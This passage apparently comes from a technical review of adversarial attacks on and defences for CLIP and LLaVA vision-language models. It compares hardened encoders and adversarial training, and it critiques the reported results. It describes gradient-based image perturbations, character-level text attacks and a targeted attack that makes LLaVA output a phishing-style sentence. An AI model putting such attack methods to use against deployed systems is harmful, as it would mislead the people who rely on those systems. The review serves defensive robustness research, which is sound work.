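| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The original CLIP classifies no images correctly at either attack radius, so all of the robustness here comes from adversarial training rather than from separating the encoders. TeCoA does best on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on. On the other datasets, TeCoA lowers clean accuracy by 13 or 19 points, depending on the training radius, while FARE lowers it by 6 or 12.

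The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. Clean accuracy on a dataset of car models fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA at the smaller radius, but only to 70.5% with FARE. On satellite images, both methods reduced CLIP's accuracy from 62.6% to between 18% and 26%. A developer who replaces the encoder therefore needs to measure the drop in accuracy on the intended task.

FARE's slight lead under attack at 4/255 comes almost entirely from one dataset, PCAM, which has two classes of tissue images. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% at both attack radii, as one would expect from a classifier that gives nearly every image the same label. An attack cannot lower such a classifier's score, so the score is not evidence of robustness. Without PCAM, FARE and TeCoA trained at 4/255 score practically the same at that radius, 31.0% and 30.9%.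 At 2/255, FARE still leads by almost four points.

Waseda and colleagues compared FARE and TeCoA on a smaller CLIP model and 16 datasets, using the full AutoAttack at 4/255. FARE again did better on clean images (50.3% to 43.3%) and slightly better under attack (22.4% to 21.8%). But its PCAM score was 48.0% both with and without the attack, and without that dataset TeCoA is ahead under attack, 21.8% to 20.7%. So FARE's main benefit is preserving more of CLIP's ordinary ability, since it is about as robust as TeCoA at 4/255.

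Leaving text out of the training may also lower accuracy. Waseda and colleagues added a second term to FARE's loss that pushes perturbed images away from detailed captions during the search for perturbations. Average robust accuracy rose from 22.4% to 25.8%, and clean accuracy from 50.3% to 51.6%. On the larger ViT-L/14, clean accuracy also improved, but average robust accuracy was 24.7%, slightly below FARE's 25.5%.

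CLIP's image encoder can run without the text encoder, but its robustness also depends partly on the texts used in its adversarial training. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed image perturbations against the caption "A photo of a …" for six animal classes. All of the perturbations lowered the image's similarity to that caption, but only 64.8% lowered its similarity to fuller descriptions written by a language model, and only 28.6% lowered a score that compares parts of the image with such descriptions. Training on perturbations that target several descriptions at once improved average robust accuracy by at least 3.85% over earlier methods on 15 datasets.

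### Retraining the text encoder

An attacker who controls the text, such as a search query, can leave the image alone. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, adapted FARE's loss to CLIP's text encoder in a method called LEAF. For a sentence S, with ψ_Org as the original text encoder, training minimises

$$\max_{S'\in C(S),\; d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(S,S')\le k} \|\psi_{\mathrm{Org}}(S)-\psi(S')\|_2^2$$

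The Levenshtein distance d_Lev is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sentence into the other, and C(S) is the set of changes that count as legitimate. The team trained with k = 1, which means one typing error per sentence.

LEAF can't use gradients to choose character changes, and trying every possible change would be too slow, so it searches in two steps. It first picks 50 random positions, inserts a space at each in turn, and keeps the position where the space moves the embedding farthest. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the embedding farthest. Every sentence takes the same number of trials regardless of length, so a graphics processor can handle a whole batch at once.

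In a comparison on a smaller CLIP model, LEAF took 3.2 seconds to perturb 128 sentences, while two versions of an existing attack, Charmer, took 15.2 and 118.2 seconds. Accuracy under attack was 59.8% after training with LEAF and 60.2% after training with either version of Charmer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe their method as an order of magnitude faster than the fastest Charmer variant, but it was about five times as fast with the 50 trials they chose for training.

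LEAF rules out changes that create a new English word, because one character can turn "cat" into "car", and an encoder that learns to treat the two alike loses a distinction it needs. Without this rule, clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% for a model with the FARE image encoder and the original text encoder. Damage to the text encoder affects image classification because the class captions pass through it.

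The next table shows the results of combining the two hardened encoders in CLIP ViT-L/14. The image attack used ε = 2/255 and the two AutoAttack components from the FARE tests. The text attack used the stronger version of Charmer, with one changed character, on a dataset of news items sorted by topic.

| Hardened encoders | Images, clean | Images, attacked | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
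| None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

The team trained the encoders separately, and each kept nearly all of its robustness when combined with the other. This is good evidence for the repair argument, and two larger CLIP models showed the same pattern. The losses in performance on clean images also add up, to 3.8 points here.

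Hardening an encoder protects only against attacks on that encoder's input. Hardening the text encoder leaves accuracy on attacked images at zero, and hardening the image encoder does not help with attacked text. The news test result does depend on the image encoder, since replacing it alone raised the clean score from 74.4% to 78.7%, but the attack changed only the text.

LEAF also helps in image search. On 1,000 queries from MSCOCO, an attacker changed up to two characters per query to make it resemble an unrelated text. With the standard ViT-L/14, the right image came first for 49.1% of queries before the attack and 30.7% after it. With both encoders hardened, the share fell from 48.7% to 40.2%. Hardening reduced the largest tested model's performance on unaltered queries more, from 60.6% to 56.0%. The new text encoders also helped Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, produce pictures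 that better matched misspelled captions, without retraining the rest of the generator.

### Which encoder is more fragile

If one encoder were much weaker than the other, a developer with limited resources could harden that one first. *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* tested for such a gap by freezing one of CLIP's encoders and retraining the other on attacked inputs. It used Facebook's Hateful Memes, a set of captioned pictures that a model must classify as hateful or not. The attacks were PGD and FGSM, a simpler method that takes a single step along the gradient. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged memes that are hateful with the share of hateful memes the model finds.

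| Model | Attacked input | F1, FGSM | F1, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Original | Image | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| Original | Text | 63.6 | 62.3 |
| Original | Both | 62.6 | 61.1 |
| Image encoder retrained | Image | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| Image encoder retrained | Both | 62.1 | 71.8 |
| Text encoder retrained | Text | 68.9 | 72.8 |
| Text encoder retrained | Both | 64.1 | 70.8 |
| Both retrained | Both | 69.9 | 71.4 |

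The study's F1 scores don't support its conclusions that the image encoder is consistently the weaker one and that only retraining both encoders brings complete recovery. Attacks on text lowered F1 slightly more than attacks on images did under both methods. Under PGD, retraining both encoders brought F1 back to only 71.4, short of the original 75.0, and retraining the image encoder alone did slightly better.

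One row is hard to explain. With PGD, attacking the text lowered the original model's score by 12.7 points. After the image encoder was retrained, also attacking the frozen text encoder did not lower the score any further. Since the text encoder had not changed, either the retrained classifier had stopped relying on text or the perturbations no longer suited the new model. With FGSM, the same extra attack lowered the score by eight points.

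The scores are also close to what a detector could get by flagging every meme as hateful. If half of the memes in a test set are hateful, such a detector gets an F1 of 66.7 for the hateful class, which is higher than any of the original model's scores under attack. F1 is therefore a poor measure of how much of its ability the model kept.

Rashid and Rivas repeated the comparison on a second dataset, of suspicious car parts, and again found that attacks on images caused the most severe and least stable losses. Two earlier papers on hateful memes reported similar results for other models. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumption* (2020), attacks on the image could do more harm than attacks on the text, even though the models relied heavily on the text. *HateProof* (2023) also found image attacks more severe overall.

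Any ranking of the two encoders by robustness depends on how much the attacker may change, and changes to pixels and characters have no common unit. In the LEAF experiments, an invisible change to an image reduced standard CLIP's accuracy to zero, while one wrong character in the text left it at 44.7%. With four or more wrong characters, accuracy on the news items was also close to zero. For a developer, it is more useful to ask which input an attacker can control. A service that searches its own photographs with queries from the public mainly needs a robust text encoder, while one that checks uploaded pictures against fixed captions mainly needs a robust image encoder.

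### Small additions to frozen encoders

FARE and LEAF change the weights of an entire encoder. Leaving the encoder unchanged and correcting its output would take less computation. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, tried this on models that place many kinds of input in one embedding space. The main one, UniBind, has encoders for images, video, audio, thermal pictures, three-dimensional point clouds and the output of event cameras, which record changes in brightness. Attacks with ε = 2/255 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 82.9% to 4.0% and its point-cloud accuracy from 71.8% to zero.

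The team attached a small network, called a projection head, to each frozen encoder. The head first learned to reproduce the encoder's output on clean inputs, then trained on perturbed ones. The researchers tried three losses for this second stage, including one similar to FARE's and one that, like TeCoA's, uses class labels. The heads contain less than 1% of the model's parameters. These are the results for UniBind with the label-based loss:

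| Input | Clean, no head | ε = 2/255, no head | Clean, with head | ε = 2/255, with head | ε = 8/255, with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9% | 4.0% | 63.8% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Thermal pictures | 72.9% | 8.9% | 74.5% | 93.0% | 98.6% |
| Point clouds | 71.8% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 53.4% | 61.5% |
| Audio | 70.6% | 7.7% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 48.3% |

For thermal images, accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy and rises with the attack radius. An effective attack cannot produce this pattern, because an attacker with a larger radius can still use every smaller perturbation or leave the input unchanged. Accuracy should therefore fall or stay level as the radius grows. The attack must not have targeted the model that was in use.

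This may be because the paper defines an adversarial input in terms of the frozen encoder and the class embeddings, but not the head. The thermal dataset has only two classes, person and background, so an attack on the encoder pushes each picture towards the opposite class. A head trained on such pictures can learn to reverse the encoder's answer, and stronger attacks are easier for it to recognise. An adaptive attacker would compute gradients through both the encoder and the head, which is straightforward because the head is an ordinary small network.

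The image results look more plausible, but they are poor. A third loss, which pulls clean and perturbed inputs of the same class together, kept clean ImageNet accuracy at 82.8%, but accuracy under attack was only 14.5% at ε = 2/255. FARE encoders kept 46% to 52% on ImageNet at that radius, although on a different model. A head can use only the information in the encoder's output, so if an attack makes the encoder produce nearly the same vector for a dog and a car, the head cannot tell them apart. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that frozen encoders may not be enough when the attack corrupts the representation badly. *RLBind* (2025) instead adapts LanguageBind, another model of this type, in two stages that bring perturbed inputs closer to both their clean versions and the matching text.

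### Attacks on both inputs

The tests of combined FARE and LEAF encoders changed either the image or the text, but never both. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that jointly computed perturbations, which they did not study, might still succeed. This is a concern because, in the 2022 comparison of CLIP and ALBEF, changing one word as well as the image made attacks on an unhardened CLIP more successful. Combined attacks were also stronger than attacks on one input in the 2020 experiments on hateful memes.

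Separate encoders do limit what a joint attack can gain. Let u and v be the image and text embeddings, scaled to length 1, and u′ and v′ the same embeddings under attack. The change in their similarity then satisfies

$$|u'\cdot v' - u\cdot v| \le \|u'-u\| + \|v'-v\|$$

The effect of a joint attack is therefore at most the sum of the shifts it causes in each encoder. Models with shared layers have no such simple bound, because a change in the text can alter how the model processes the image. If attacks could barely shift the embeddings from either of CLIP's encoders, the model would be safe against joint attacks without any joint training.

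Current encoders are far from that point. With the FARE encoder, an attack on the image alone overturns more than a third of the answers on ImageNet at ε = 2/255. Many of the remaining answers may survive by such a small margin that changing one character of the text could overturn them too. The separate scores of 46.0% and 63.2% do not show how many answers would survive both attacks, partly because they come from different tasks. LEAF's tests also leave out attacks that replace whole words, because these often change a sentence's meaning.

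A developer can also train the two encoders together, though this loses some modularity. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) does this with MMCoA, which uses one loss to pull the embedding of an attacked image towards that of the correct text, and another to pull the embedding of an attacked text towards that of the clean image. Both losses pair an attacked input with a clean one, so the encoders still never train on a pair in which the attacker has changed both the image and the text.

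## Replacing or adding image encoders in LLaVA

FARE and TeCoA make CLIP's image encoder harder to fool in classification. LLaVA needs more from its encoder than a classifier does, because a small projector passes the encoder's vectors to a language model, which writes free text from them. Any change an attack makes to those vectors can affect the answer. A white-box attacker computes gradients through the language model, the projector and the encoder together.

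Developers can give LLaVA a robust encoder in two ways. The first, which takes less compute, is to swap in an encoder whose output stays close to CLIP's, as FARE's does, and leave everything else unchanged. The projector and language model were trained to use only CLIP's image vectors, so the new encoder must produce nearly the same vectors for ordinary images. The second is to choose an encoder with far more adversarial training, even if its vectors differ from CLIP's, and train the projector and language model to use them.

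In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) argue that the constraint limits robustness and that FARE's short training, meant to preserve CLIP's general abilities, is too little for a strong defence. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) extend the comparison to more encoders and stronger training in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Their main experiments use LLaVA-1.5 with a seven-billion-parameter language model.

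### How the tests score captions and answers

Both papers score captions with CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh introduced in 2015. It measures how many phrases a generated caption c shares with the captions s_1 to s_m that people wrote for the same image. For phrases of n words, each caption becomes a vector gⁿ with one entry per phrase. The entry is larger if the phrase is frequent in the caption and smaller if it is common across the whole dataset, so "a picture of" counts for little and "fire hydrant" for a lot. The score averages the cosine similarity over the human captions and over phrase lengths from one to four words:

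$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

The commonly used version of CIDEr also penalises differences in length and multiplies the result by 10. Papers usually report that number times 100, so a score can exceed 100 and is not a percentage. LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder scores about 121 on unaltered COCO (MSCOCO) photographs. A score near zero means that the caption shares almost no distinctive phrases with the human ones. One example in the 2026 paper uses a photograph of a baseball player waiting for the ball. Under attack, LLaVA with CLIP described a man in a wheelchair with luggage, and LLaVA with FARE described a woman walking away from motorcycles. A version with a more robust encoder still described a baseball player.

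The captioning tests use COCO and Flickr30K. The question-answering tests, which the papers score by accuracy, use VQAv2 (general questions about photographs), OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge), VizWiz (questions from blind people) and TextVQA (questions about text in the image).

Malik and colleagues attacked 500 images per dataset in two ways. The simpler attack runs 100 steps of APGD against one correct caption or answer. The stronger one, APGD-Ensemble, runs APGD against several correct captions or answers, sets aside the images on which the model has already failed, and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision. At ε = 8/255, LLaVA with CLIP answered 26.3% of VQAv2 questions correctly under the simpler attack and none under APGD-Ensemble.

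### Testing an encoder before training LLaVA around it

Training LLaVA anew for every candidate encoder is expensive, so Malik and colleagues first test whether the encoder's vectors contain the kind of information that CLIP's do. They freeze the robust encoder φ_r and CLIP's image encoder φ_c and train only a matrix W, which maps the vectors of the first to those of the second. For a batch of B images, the loss is

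$$\mathcal{L}(W) = 1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\big(W\phi_r(x_i),\,\phi_c(x_i)\big)$$

The algorithm in the paper's appendix instead minimises the squared distance between the two vectors, as *Robust-LLaVA* does. After training, Wφ_r(x) can replace CLIP's image embedding, so the team compares it with CLIP's text embeddings to classify images from several datasets without further training. The team then attacks the images with ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255 to lower their similarity to the correct label. An encoder passes if it classifies well under this attack. Because the matrix is linear and cannot add visual knowledge, a good result means that the robust encoder's output already contained the information in an accessible form. LLaVA's projector, which is also small, should then be able to pass it on.

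Four of the candidate encoders, including a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101, were adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. The other two, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, were larger. They were adversarially trained on web-scale data with CLIP's frozen text encoder as the classifier, then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. The AdvXL encoders kept most of their robustness through the mapping. In the 2025 version of the test, the ViT-B/16 and the ResNet-101 fell below 60% under attack on every dataset.

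The test predicted the later results correctly, but only three of the encoders it covered were later used in LLaVA training: the two AdvXL models, which did well, and the ViT-B/16, which did badly. Their sizes and training data already suggested this order. The two encoders that eventually did best were not in the published test. A more convincing check would include encoders of similar size that the test ranks differently.

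### Clean and attacked scores with a new encoder

LLaVA's training has two stages. The first trains only the projector, on captioned images. The second trains the projector and the language model to follow instructions about images. The image encoder normally stays frozen throughout. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA this way, without attacks, with several different encoders. Because the published versions of FARE and a related method, Sim-CLIP, used smaller images, they also retrained both at LLaVA's resolution of 336 × 336 pixels, with a radius of 4/255.

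They chose AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder the same size as CLIP's ViT-L/14. It was adversarially trained on web-scale data of images with text, but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives averages over the two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and the four question datasets (accuracy) under the ensemble attack at ε = 8/255.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
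|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The paper's reported gains of 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy are the differences between AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE under attack. On clean images, AdvXLCLIP-L also scores higher than FARE, but about four CIDEr points and under three percentage points of accuracy lower than CLIP. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, scored 122.7 CIDEr on clean COCO images, slightly above CLIP's 121.3, and 57.2 under attack. An attack at this radius still roughly halves the best models' scores.

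AdvXL-G has a large loss in accuracy on TextVQA that the averages don't show. Clean accuracy was 42.9% with CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 22.6% with AdvXL-G. A developer who chose AdvXL-G for its robustness would get a model that reads text in images about half as well as one using CLIP. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's object labels may have weakened the encoder's ability to recognise writing.

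Clean scores also don't show how well a model handles poor-quality images. The 2026 appendix reports how much of its COCO score each model loses between the mildest and most severe levels of a corruption. With reduced contrast, the loss was 31% for CLIP and about 95% for AdvXLCLIP-L. With fog, it was 14% for CLIP, 61% for AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% for FARE. The ordinary CLIP encoder could therefore be the safer choice for an outdoor camera, where fog is far more likely than an attack.

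The comparison changes both the constraint on the encoder's output and the amount of adversarial training. FARE saw ImageNet twice, while AdvXLCLIP-L trained on attacked images at web scale. An encoder with that much training that also stayed close to CLIP might do just as well. The appendix helps to separate the effect of the encoder from that of training the language model. It includes a version of FARE for which, according to the caption, the team fully retrained the rest of LLaVA. This version scored 117.3 on clean COCO images, compared with 108.7 in the main comparison. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255 it scored 18.0, almost the same as the 17.9 in the main comparison, while AdvXL-G scored 47.1 under the same conditions. It therefore seems that adapting the language model to a robust encoder restores performance on clean images, while the robustness comes from the encoder.

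Malik and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training on images with text, and not scale alone, makes an encoder suitable. Their experiments cannot establish this, because the encoders whose adversarial training lacked text were also the ones that used only ImageNet data, and none of them had large-scale adversarial training on images alone.

AdvXLCLIP-L also has an advantage against targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence such as "Please Reset Your Password". With 10,000 steps of APGD, nearly all attempts succeeded against the CLIP version. FARE gave some protection at 4/255 and little at 8/255, while AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks at both radii. This test used only 25 images with three target sentences each.

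AdvXLCLIP-L also outperformed CLIP and FARE in OpenFlamingo, which uses cross-attention instead of token insertion. However, the paper gives only the average of clean and attacked scores, which does not show how much of the gain is robustness.

### Adversarial training of the projector and language model

In the comparison so far, LLaVA itself never trained on attacked images. Malik and colleagues next added adversarial training to the instruction stage. Three steps of PGD search for a perturbation within 4/255 that makes the correct answer as improbable as possible, and training then makes that answer more probable for the perturbed image. Although the authors call this end-to-end training, the updates by default reach only the projector and the language model. The attack passes through the image encoder, whose weights stay fixed. These are the results at ε = 8/255:

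| Encoder and training | Captions: clean | Simple attack | Ensemble attack | Questions: clean | Simple attack | Ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, adversarial | 54.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 36.6% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

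With the ordinary CLIP encoder, adversarial training nearly halved the clean captioning score and also lowered the score under the simple attack. The score under the ensemble attack was already near zero without adversarial training. Starting adversarial training in the first stage did not help much. The clean captioning score was 60.8, and the score under the ensemble attack was near zero.

A likely reason is that a fragile encoder gives the language model too little to learn from. If a perturbation can move CLIP's vectors almost anywhere, the vectors for an attacked photograph of a dog contain little evidence of a dog. The training still rewards the answer "dog", so the language model can improve on such examples only by relying less on the image and more on common patterns in questions and answers. This also makes its answers about clean images worse. Malik and colleagues give a similar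 explanation, that the training destabilises the link between image and language, and cite concurrent work that reports the same failure.

The paper concludes that a robust encoder is a strict prerequisite for adversarial training of the whole model. The experiment supports this only for training with a frozen encoder, because CLIP could not become robust while its weights were fixed. FARE and TeCoA show that CLIP can become robust when its weights are updated. The paper does not report results for a LLaVA that starts with an ordinary encoder and updates it while training on attacked images.

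With AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training helped most clearly on questions, where it raised the score by 4.3 points under the ensemble attack but lowered it by 2.4 points on clean images. In captioning, it raised the CIDEr score by 1.9 points under attack and lowered it by 4.0 on clean images, so a developer who mainly needs captions might reasonably skip this step. Letting the encoder's weights change during the adversarial instruction stage lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, probably because a short training run on instruction data undid part of the much longer adversarial pre-training. Applying adversarial training in both stages gave 42.0 for captions and 30.7% for questions, about the same as applying it in the second stage alone.

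The number of PGD steps in training made little difference. Captioning scores were 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7 with one, three and five steps. With 500 images per dataset, gaps of about one point could be due to chance.

A model that resists attacks could still hallucinate objects, so the team also ran POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture. The F1 score was 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE, 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84.8 after adversarial training of LLaVA. This was the only clean test in which that training improved on ordinary training with the same encoder.

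### Improving the swapped-in encoder with captions

Swapping in an encoder remains attractive because the developer needn't retrain LLaVA. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, tried to get more from it by changing the loss. Their method, DAFT, keeps FARE's requirement that the embedding of the perturbed image z stay close to CLIP's embedding of the clean image x, and adds a term for captions:

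$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^-)) - \cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^+)) + a,\; 0\big) + \gamma\,\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)-\phi(z)\|_2^2$$

Here t⁺ is the image's own caption, and t⁻ is the other caption in the batch currently most similar to the perturbed image. The caption term is zero once the perturbed image is more similar to t⁺ than to t⁻ by at least a. The team set a to 0.2, and the weight γ is 0.5. PGD maximises the same loss to find z, so each perturbation pushes the image away from both its caption and its clean embedding.

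Performance depends heavily on the choice of t⁻. Using the least similar caption instead lowered the average captioning score at ε = 2/255 from 41.5 to 6.7. An unrelated caption is already far away, so the caption term soon stops providing a useful training signal.

The next table gives averages for the same six datasets, now with 1,000 images each and a two-stage attack like the ensemble attack above.

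| Swapped-in encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, ε = 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 102.4 | 3.1 | 55.3% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0% | 21.3% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5% | 24.5% |

TeCoA's training loss does not keep the vectors close to CLIP's, and its clean captioning score falls by more than a third. DAFT scores 2.1 CIDEr points higher than FARE under attack but 1.9 lower on clean images, so it mostly trades clean performance for robustness. On TextVQA, it did slightly worse than FARE in both conditions. Waseda and colleagues had already used detailed captions in a similar way for classification and also found modest gains.

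Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every method on COCO, which is also one of the test datasets, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the other papers. The improvement over FARE within each paper is a fairer comparison. On COCO at 4/255, DAFT scored 48.1 and FARE 45.2. In *Robust-LLaVA*, the version with AdvXL-G scored 76.6 and FARE 35.1. Changing the loss in a short fine-tuning run evidently helps much less than using an encoder with large-scale adversarial pre-training. Malik and colleagues found the same with AdPO, a method that trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs over those that an attack produces. It improved on FARE but remained weak under the ensemble attack.

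### Models with several image encoders

Some developers give a vision-language model two image encoders so that one can supply details that the other misses. A second encoder could also help against attacks if an attacker had to fool both. The 2026 appendix reports tests of pairs of encoders in LLaVA, with the language model fully retrained. It gives CIDEr scores on COCO under the simple APGD attack.

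| Encoders | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 61.1 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 | 49.3 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 | 77.1 |

Each pair of encoders is about as robust as its weaker member. At 4/255, AdvXL-G scores 93.2 alone, 64.8 when paired with FARE, and 18.1 when paired with CLIP. The score with FARE is barely higher than FARE's score alone. Even pairing two robust encoders therefore adds a second encoder's computation for almost no extra robustness. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern under the ensemble attack and concluded that the least robust encoder limits the robustness of the whole model.

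The reason is that joining features is not a vote. In a vote, each encoder would lead to its own answer, and a majority would decide. A typical model with two encoders instead joins their vectors a and b into one longer vector, which the projector multiplies by a matrix. This matrix has one block of columns for each encoder:

$$P\begin{bmatrix}a\\ b\end{bmatrix} = P_a\,a + P_b\,b$$

If an attack changes b to b′, the sum changes by P_b(b′ − b), however accurate a is. The language model receives only this sum, so it can't fall back on a separate answer from the first encoder. Later layers could in principle detect a conflict between the two parts, but ordinary training includes only clean images, on which the encoders agree, so the model is never trained to handle one. Weighting each encoder by how well it agrees with others would require a different design.

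The clean scores suggest a further reason. On unaltered images, the model with AdvXL-G and CLIP performs almost exactly like one with CLIP alone, including on TextVQA, where adding CLIP raises accuracy from 24.3% to 46.2%. CLIP's vectors are more informative on clean images, so the language model learns during training to depend on them and makes little use of the robust encoder, even during an attack.

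*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that combined DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, with either CLIP or SigLIP, which resembles CLIP. To isolate the effect of one corrupted encoder, the researchers perturbed only the image given to DINOv2 and gave the other encoder the clean image. At ε = 8/255, the COCO score fell from 113.8 to 6.0 with CLIP and from 125.9 to 25.2 with SigLIP.

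A real attacker could not corrupt only DINOv2's input, because both encoders receive the same file, but leaving the other encoder's input clean only makes the attack harder. CLIP received the clean picture, and this hardly helped. Performance fell less with SigLIP, which fits the idea that the damage depends on which encoder the language model relies on. Without any attack, the pair with CLIP answered 15.1% of TextVQA questions, much closer to DINOv2 alone (10.4%) than to CLIP alone (about 37%). The pair with SigLIP answered 50.5%, close to SigLIP alone (55.1%). When DINOv2's input was corrupted, the model that relied on DINOv2 lost nearly all its performance, while the one that relied on SigLIP kept a little more.

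### Encoder type, resolution and language model size

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also varied individual components of LLaVA-style models, none of which had adversarial training. The table shows COCO CIDEr scores at ε = 8/255. APGD ran for 100 steps and FGSM for one. The language model has seven billion parameters in every row except the last.

| Encoder and image width | Clean | FGSM | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
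| CLIP, 224 pixels | 116.4 | 94.2 | 6.3 |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 119.0 | 95.6 | 12.5 |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | 118.7 | 94.1 | 7.3 |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | 124.1 | 92.4 | 6.9 |
| DINOv2, 224 pixels | 104.8 | 81.8 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet classifier, 224 pixels | 101.6 | 69.1 | 2.7 |
| CLIP, 336 pixels, 13 billion parameters | 123.7 | 106.4 | 7.0 |

CLIP and SigLIP appear clearly more robust than DINOv2 and the ImageNet classifier under FGSM, but all the models fail under APGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have wrongly suggested that the choice of encoder gives protection.

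Higher resolution raised CLIP's attacked score on COCO and slightly lowered SigLIP's. One would not expect higher resolution to help in general, because an image 336 pixels wide gives the attacker 2.25 times as many pixels to alter as one 224 pixels wide. The study's results are too inconsistent to show whether it does. At a radius of 4/255, CLIP scored 87.1 under APGD at 224 pixels and only 30.2 at 336 pixels, but at 8/255 the higher resolution scored better. Wang and colleagues report 4.1 for LLaVA with CLIP at 4/255, so the 87.1 almost certainly means that the attack missed perturbations that would have lowered the score.

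Increasing the language model from seven to 13 billion parameters lowered the COCO score under attack but raised VQAv2 accuracy under attack from 26.7% to 33.6%. The VQAv2 scores are doubtful evidence of robustness, since the ensemble attack of 2026 cut a similar model's accuracy from 26.3% to zero. At radii of 4/255 and 16/255, most of the study's attacked scores for the larger model are identical to those for the smaller one. This looks like a copying error and leaves only one usable radius.

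Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that size makes no consistent difference because the attack corrupts the encoder's output before the language model receives it. Transfer tests by Malik and colleagues support this. They computed perturbations on LLaVA with CLIP and tested the perturbed images on LLaVA with FARE, which has the same type of language model. At 4/255 the COCO score was 117.4, almost equal to the clean score of 117.9. Perturbations computed on the FARE version lowered it to 35.4. Having the same type of language model therefore did little to help the attack transfer. Testing only with perturbations computed on the CLIP version would have made FARE look almost invulnerable.

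### Random noise and altered prompts

A developer who cannot retrain anything could add random noise to each image before the model processes it. When Malik and colleagues did this with an ordinary LLaVA, scores on attacked images rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and scores on clean images hardly changed. Adversarial perturbations are finely tuned, so noise partly undoes them. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for an attacked image and for its clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With the adversarially trained AdvXLCLIP-L, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could do little to increase it.

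Some of these tests assume an attacker who has the model's weights but does not know about the noise. The main tests include a better-informed attacker who averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image, and noise still helped. However, the authors say the benefit does not extend to fully adaptive white-box attacks. They call the setting "black-box", although the attacker has the weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of the defence. Noise may hinder attackers who reuse standard tools, but it cannot replace a robust encoder.

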